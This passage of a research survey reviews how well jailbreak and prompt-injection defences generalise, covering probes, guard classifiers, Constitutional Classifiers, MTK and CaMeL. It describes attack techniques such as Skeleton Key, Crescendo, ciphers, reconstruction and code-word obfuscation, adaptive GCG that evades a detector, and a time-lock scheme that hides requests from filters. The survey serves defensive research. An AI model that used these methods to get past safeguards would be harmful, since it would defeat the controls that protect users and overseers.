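Six of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. For these eleven, which made up most of the datasets, a classifier could label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For every feature j he compared its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight when dataset i was missing:

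retention of j = the smallest value of w_j(without i) / w_j, over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature that was much more common in malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. When features with retention below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they make up 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B, a larger model. The share for Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

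Deleting the 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points because other features substituted for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a 1.75-point drop to a 0.7-point gain.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined shortcuts more directly. The researchers trained probes for seven language models, each time on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same two datasets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful datasets the probes had not seen, accuracy ranged from 0% to 43.4%. On an unseen harmless dataset it was between 79% and 95%, so the probes mostly failed by classifying unfamiliar attacks as harmless.

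Their probes did much worse on these attacks than Fomin's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the better of their two probes caught 41.7% of AdvBench, compared with 90.8% for his. Fomin had trained his on many more datasets, including one that resembled AdvBench. The studies also used different classifiers and samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that varied training sources help.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, so they were responding largely to the phrasing. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained words such as "kill". When a language model rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. This result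 is weaker evidence, since the probes tended to call unfamiliar prompts harmless anyway.

Counting words and short phrases worked nearly as well as reading activations. Naive Bayes, the spam-filtering method of 2004, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found a simple word-based detector competitive on one of its outside tests, a benchmark of injections and deceptively similar harmless prompts. Larger neural classifiers did best overall, but no detector led on every test.

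The language models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three models classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly on all four datasets, including the attacks that had defeated the probes. The information was therefore available in the models, but the probes had not learned to use it.

However, most of those prompts were plain harmful requests. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B the same kind of question about hidden instructions, and the share it caught ranged from 11% to 93% depending on how he worded the question. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

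### Guard classifiers on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of ten downloadable guard classifiers on prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study.

| Guard classifier | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
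| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The guard with the highest score on public prompts lost 57 points. Young suggests that its developers may have trained it on some of those prompts, but notes that his data cannot prove this. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, mainly because its score on public prompts was already low.

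The new prompts were also harder. Most placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, whereas many public ones stated their purpose openly. A guard might have missed such prompts even if similar ones had been public for years. The mix of prompts also differed. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most guards correctly allowed, while 135 of the 145 new ones were attacks, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 93% on the new prompts. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, so the three best scores in the last column are indistinguishable. A drop of 57 points is far outside that margin, but it reflects the combined effect of novelty, difficulty and the different mix.

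Guards also miss different kinds of attack. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing guards on ten kinds of jailbreak. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, caught every prompt of four kinds and none of two others. Llama Guard 4, also from Meta, caught at least 97% of those two kinds, but only 49% of one that PromptGuard always caught. Chang and colleagues did not control the guards' training data, so the results cannot show which kinds were absent from it.

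A filter can reach a high detection rate by flagging most prompts, including harmless ones. In Fomin's comparison, an injection detector by the company Deepset caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Where learning did carry over

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model and may want to keep secret. The researchers trained the detector four times, each time leaving out a different one of four attack families. It caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the omitted families and raised no false alarms.

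All four families try to extract the same thing, so their prompts may have much in common. The defender here is like the one who looks for worms that exploit a known software flaw. Four families is also a small sample, and a fifth might work differently. Fomin's probe, which had to cover many kinds of attack, caught 79% of password-extraction attempts when he held them out of the training data.

Reš and colleagues report another kind of transfer. They used known jailbreaks to develop a rule that inserts punctuation into every prompt before the model processes it, and the same rule worked on 33 language models without retraining. On their scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the model fully carried out the harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2, though some attacks still received the highest scores. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only slightly,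 from 8.62 to 8.35.

Attacks also change over time, and Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed detector becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, when users were sharing jailbreaks on public websites. They used votes on one of these sites to estimate the daily popularity of some of the jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

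Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on recent prompts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. It worked because most new jailbreaks developed gradually from earlier ones. A detector that fails to recognise an entirely new kind of attack will label it wrongly, so they also built a monitor that checks whether a suspicious text makes a model answer other harmful questions. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but found some new kinds that the detector had not.

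None of these results covers an attacker who studies the defence. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers ignore the detector, Reš and colleagues used fixed attack prompts, and Fomin states that a small gap on held-out data does not imply resistance to adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

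### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 attack prompts independently and at random from some source, and a filter stops them all. If the filter's true failure rate on that source is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The largest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If a filter has no failures on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from one source, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.03% of prompts from that source. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts tested. AdvGuard raised no false alarms on roughly 1,000 harmless prompts per test, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

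A limit of 0.03% is less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, 10,000 independent attempts produce three successes on average, and the probability of at least one is 95%. The actual rate may be lower, but the test cannot rule out 0.03%. More generally, if a test of n prompts finds no failures, then at the highest failure rate compatible with that result, the probability of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

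| Prompts in the clean test | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3% |

A tester therefore needs to run far more than 10,000 prompts without a failure to be confident that a system will withstand 10,000 attempts. Testers who record only one response per prompt may also underestimate the failure rate, because an attacker can send the same prompt again and get a different response. Akinrele and Gowda cite evidence that sampling more responses reveals substantially more harmful behaviour.

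The calculation requires independent draws. If a tester sends 10,000 copies of one prompt to a filter that always gives the same verdict, the sample size is effectively 1, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%. The attack set that *Beyond AUROC* criticises has a milder form of this problem, since its prompts vary in their added text but provide only one example of a harmful request.

The limit also applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose one kind of attack makes up one in 100,000 prompts from that source, and the filter misses it every time. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, so the filter will probably pass the test, but an attacker who uses this kind of attack will succeed on the first attempt.

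## 2024 to 2026: making few examples cover more, and defences that do not learn attacks

An unfamiliar kind of attack may get past a filter on the first attempt, so the filter's usefulness depends heavily on how often attackers invent new kinds. If most new jailbreaks reuse a limited number of tricks, a few examples of each trick could represent an enormous number of prompts. This is the strongest reply to Hamm and Mehra because it accepts that the input space is vast and the examples are few.

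### One example turned into a thousand

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defender can block a new jailbreak after seeing it once. They did not try to build a filter that withstands every attack in advance.

1. The defender observes one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies.
2. A language model summarises how each example works and writes jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
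3. The defender trains a guard classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.

On new prompts from the same six strategies, this reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% across three language models, so roughly 4 in 1,000 previously successful attacks still worked. On modified versions of the strategies, the reduction was 93.6%, and roughly 64 in 1,000 still worked.

Most of the improvement came from the variants. Across both tests combined, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the variants. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write regular expressions, text patterns similar to worm signatures. These worked well on the same strategies but lost far more of their effectiveness on the modified ones.

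| Strategy | Version the defender saw | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Request in Morse code |
| Crescendo | Conversation that leads up to the request gradually | The same, with the user's turns in leetspeak or base64 |
| Many-shot | Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| ReNeLLM | Request inside a table or program to complete | Request inside a paragraph to complete |
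| Skeleton Key | Instruction to add a warning instead of refusing | The same, plus a prescribed opening word |
| PAIR | Wording that another model refines step by step | The same, plus misspellings, translated words and random characters |

Every modified attack is a close variant of one the defender had seen. The test therefore shows that one example can cover a family of attacks, but not that examples from six families protect against a seventh. Covering families may still matter most in practice, since Piet and colleagues found that most new jailbreaks in 2023 developed gradually from earlier ones.

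Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check of the model's outputs finds successful jailbreaks, and they warn against relying on the method where a single harmful answer could do great damage. Learning worm signatures from mistakes had the same drawback. Peng and colleagues add that an attacker who knows how the defender generates variants might design attacks to get around it, but they did not test this.

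### Recurring components

Jailbreak dictionary learning, a 2025 approach, treats new attacks as combinations of recurring components. If there are 20 components and each prompt uses three, attackers can make 1,140 combinations, but a defender might need examples of only the 20 components. The modified version of Crescendo fits this idea well because it combines a gradual conversation with a familiar encoding.

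A fair test of the idea has to distinguish new kinds of attack from attacks that are only recent. A jailbreak published after a defender's training data was collected may consist entirely of old components, so holding out attacks by date mainly tests whether the defence handles new combinations of known components. To test protection against a new kind of attack, researchers have to leave a component out of training altogether.

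Models' activations provide some evidence for shared structure. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) represents the effect of each type of jailbreak on a model's activations as a vector and compares the vectors' directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. If each vector were the sum of one common part and an unrelated part of its own, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that the common part made up half of the vector's squared length.

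Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak from the activations also made other types less successful. This held even for the vector for GCG, an automatic search that appends strings of gibberish to a request.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports similar transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text as input. A defence using a direction estimated from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in one harm category, such as violence, substantially reduced attack success in four other categories. The experiment varied the topic of the requests within one collection of attacks, so it is weaker evidence about new attack methods.

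An attacker who knows which shared direction the defender monitors can try to avoid it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, using HiddenDetect, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal. In one test, HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks. When GCG's search also minimised the similarity that HiddenDetect measures, the detector caught 4% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, another open model. Existing attacks can therefore share features that they do not need in order to succeed.

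### Rules about content

A defender can also describe what the attacker wants to obtain instead of how the attacker asks for it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted and which is restricted. For example, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

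A language model then wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translated and paraphrased these texts and disguised them with jailbreaking techniques. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on the results. One screens prompts. The other checks the protected model's answer as it is generated and stops it once the predicted harmfulness exceeds a threshold.

Describing content limits the attacker more than listing attacks does. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can word the prompt in countless ways, but the answer must still contain usable instructions. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues had trained a language model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but this did not reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to program code.

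The classifiers still learned from attacks, because their training data included known jailbreaking techniques and new jailbreaks that a model wrote from descriptions of old ones. The rules cover a subject, such as chemical weapons, and the attack examples help the classifiers recognise that subject when an attack disguises it.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's, although nine contained answers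 to more than six.

In the most successful reports, testers mainly either reworded a question until it sounded harmless or obtained very long answers that collected points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the testers mostly exploited the grading, not the classifiers.

This prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which makes its resistance much less impressive. A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

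Sharma and colleagues tested this version on 5,681 automatically generated attempts built from components and text transformations that were absent from the training augmentations. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. Holding out the components themselves makes this better evidence of protection from new attacks than a test that holds out only recent attacks. But as many as 284 attempts may still have succeeded, and the bounty hunters had attacked the earlier prototype, not this version.

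### What got through, and the second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, such as program code, and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so a classifier that checks only the answer may not flag it.

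The rules about content had not removed the attacker's freedom, because a harmful answer can also take countless forms. But disguises make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in plain text, but only 32.3% under one attack that used a disguise and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

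Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This raised the cost of the safeguards by half, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, a linear probe reads the protected model's own activations, which the model has to compute anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores are then combined:

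final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The separate classifier and the probe make fairly different errors, so together they miss less than either does alone. The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

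| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

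The savings in computation are very large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final system were as easy to defeat as the oldest one, testers would expect about 3.7 high-risk failures in 198,000 attempts. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent, which they are not.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but one may still exist. In the same kind of testing, no attack got detailed answers to every question from the system with two classifiers in sequence, yet experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

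### Filters with less computing power than the model

Cunningham and colleagues reduced compute use by making their filters small, and a filter normally uses much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in compute can make reliable filtering of prompts impossible.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that one person can set up quickly but others can solve only slowly. The attacker chooses two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

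r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r is believed to need t squarings, one after another, and extra processors do not help. The attacker knows p and q and can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the attacker calculates 2^4 = 16. A solver without the primes has to square ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. In a real puzzle, t is so large that repeated squaring takes more time than the filter has.

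The attack then has three steps.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. A small language model writes an innocent-looking prompt. Such models use random numbers to choose their words, and the attacker substitutes the puzzle and the encrypted request for these numbers.
3. The target model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

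A filter with much less computing time than the target model cannot distinguish the substituted numbers from random ones, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from any other that the small model might write. More training examples would not help the filter, because the limit comes from its computing time and not from a lack of examples, as in Hamm and Mehra's argument.

The theorem proves only that such a target model exists, not that today's models behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Two further theorems cover stronger filters, which can run for any polynomial amount of time. They rely on weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles, namely that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. But both require a model built to help the attacker, either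 by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for the attacker to use.

A separate theorem concerns filters that read the answer, when neither the model nor the filter can check directly whether it is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a known poison are easier to judge if the model writes them in plain language.

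The results do not rule out all defences. The main theorem does not cover filters that have as much computing time as the model, or that read the model's internal activations, as the probe of Cunningham and colleagues does. A defender could also rewrite prompts before the model reads them, which might destroy the hidden numbers. Ball and colleagues show that rewriting also fails if a watermark can survive it, but they note that fully provable watermarks of this kind do not yet exist.

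### Detection without examples of jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the model. Their detector, MTK, learns what ordinary prompts look like and treats deviations as suspicious, much as Song and colleagues recommended for network traffic. It follows a prompt through all the layers of the network instead of examining only one.

To use MTK, the defender first collects 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts as reference points, none of them jailbreaks. A quarter of the harmless prompts merely sound dangerous, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake.

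1. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
2. It notes the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts in this list and takes the average. If they fill the first ten places, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts come before them, it is 45.5.
3. The averages from all the layers form a sequence, and a program fitted only to sequences from harmless prompts flags unusual ones.

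A harmless prompt's internal representation should stay close to those of other harmless prompts through all the model's layers. Zhang and colleagues found that a jailbreak's representation often moves towards those of harmful prompts in the middle layers, then towards those of harmless prompts in later layers, when the model is about to comply.

In one test on GCG attacks, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks. It raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and on 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The 5% rate is about a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, MTK would raise about 53 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught.

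It did much better than four other detectors against adaptive attacks tailored to each detector. MTK still caught 76% of these attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, while the others caught at most 28%. On Llama 2, 72% of the attacks produced a harmful answer. The share that both did so and escaped detection was therefore

0.72 × (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six.

These figures may overstate the protection because of gradient masking. A position in a sorted list changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the attack had to use a smoother approximation. An attack by another group would be a stronger test.

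### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Some defenders do not try to recognise attacks. This is easiest with prompt injection, where the user is honest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends a general rule for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action.

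CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and others (2025), applies this rule with two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Ben's address in an email and send him the budget.

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the address and sends the budget there.
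2. The interpreter runs this program. To extract the address, it gives the email to the second model, which cannot use tools or send instructions to the first.
3. The interpreter stores the extracted address as a variable, with a label that records where it came from.
4. Before every use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy.

An instruction to delete all files, hidden in the email, has no effect because no step of the program deletes files. Hidden text can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's, but a policy that lets the budget go only to approved recipients would block the message.

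Labels also have to carry over when programs combine data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels for both confidentiality and trustworthiness. Under the usual rules for such labels, a summary of two documents may go only to people who may read both, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy document. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cy may read the other, only Ben may receive the summary.

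The interpreter blocks any tool use that the policy forbids, whatever the email contains, because it treats the extracted text only as data. This guarantee does not depend on examples of attacks.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the guarantee in designs of this kind assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. These designs therefore offer no protection from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. The guarantee also depends on the policy forbidding the right things. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a subset of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

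An attacker can still do harm without breaking the rules. If a web page contains a false price, the second model may report it and the assistant may pass it on to the user. If the policy approves both Ben and Cy as recipients, a deceptive email can redirect a message meant for Ben to Cy.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* acknowledges that agents built to provide this guarantee can no longer carry out arbitrary tasks. The clearest example is a request such as "do whatever this email asks", which would require the planner to take its instructions from the untrusted text.

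Tasks that depend on what the agent finds along the way are also difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner must write the whole plan without seeing the screen. If each of ten steps could lead to either of two screens, there are 1,024 possible paths. In the experiments, planning in advance still worked for many tasks, especially when the planner could make several attempts. Performance fell and costs rose when the request did not describe the starting situation.

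### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The agency therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection may also be much worse.

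CaMeL is consistent with this assessment, because the model that reads the email can still be fooled. CaMeL restores the separation in the interpreter, outside the model, which limits what a fooled model can do. According to The Record, the NCSC similarly calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. It says organisations have to manage the risk through careful design and operation, which may mean using such systems for fewer purposes.

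Developers are similarly cautious about jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, write that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing of their classifiers to reveal more weaknesses, and recommended combining them with monitoring and rapid response.
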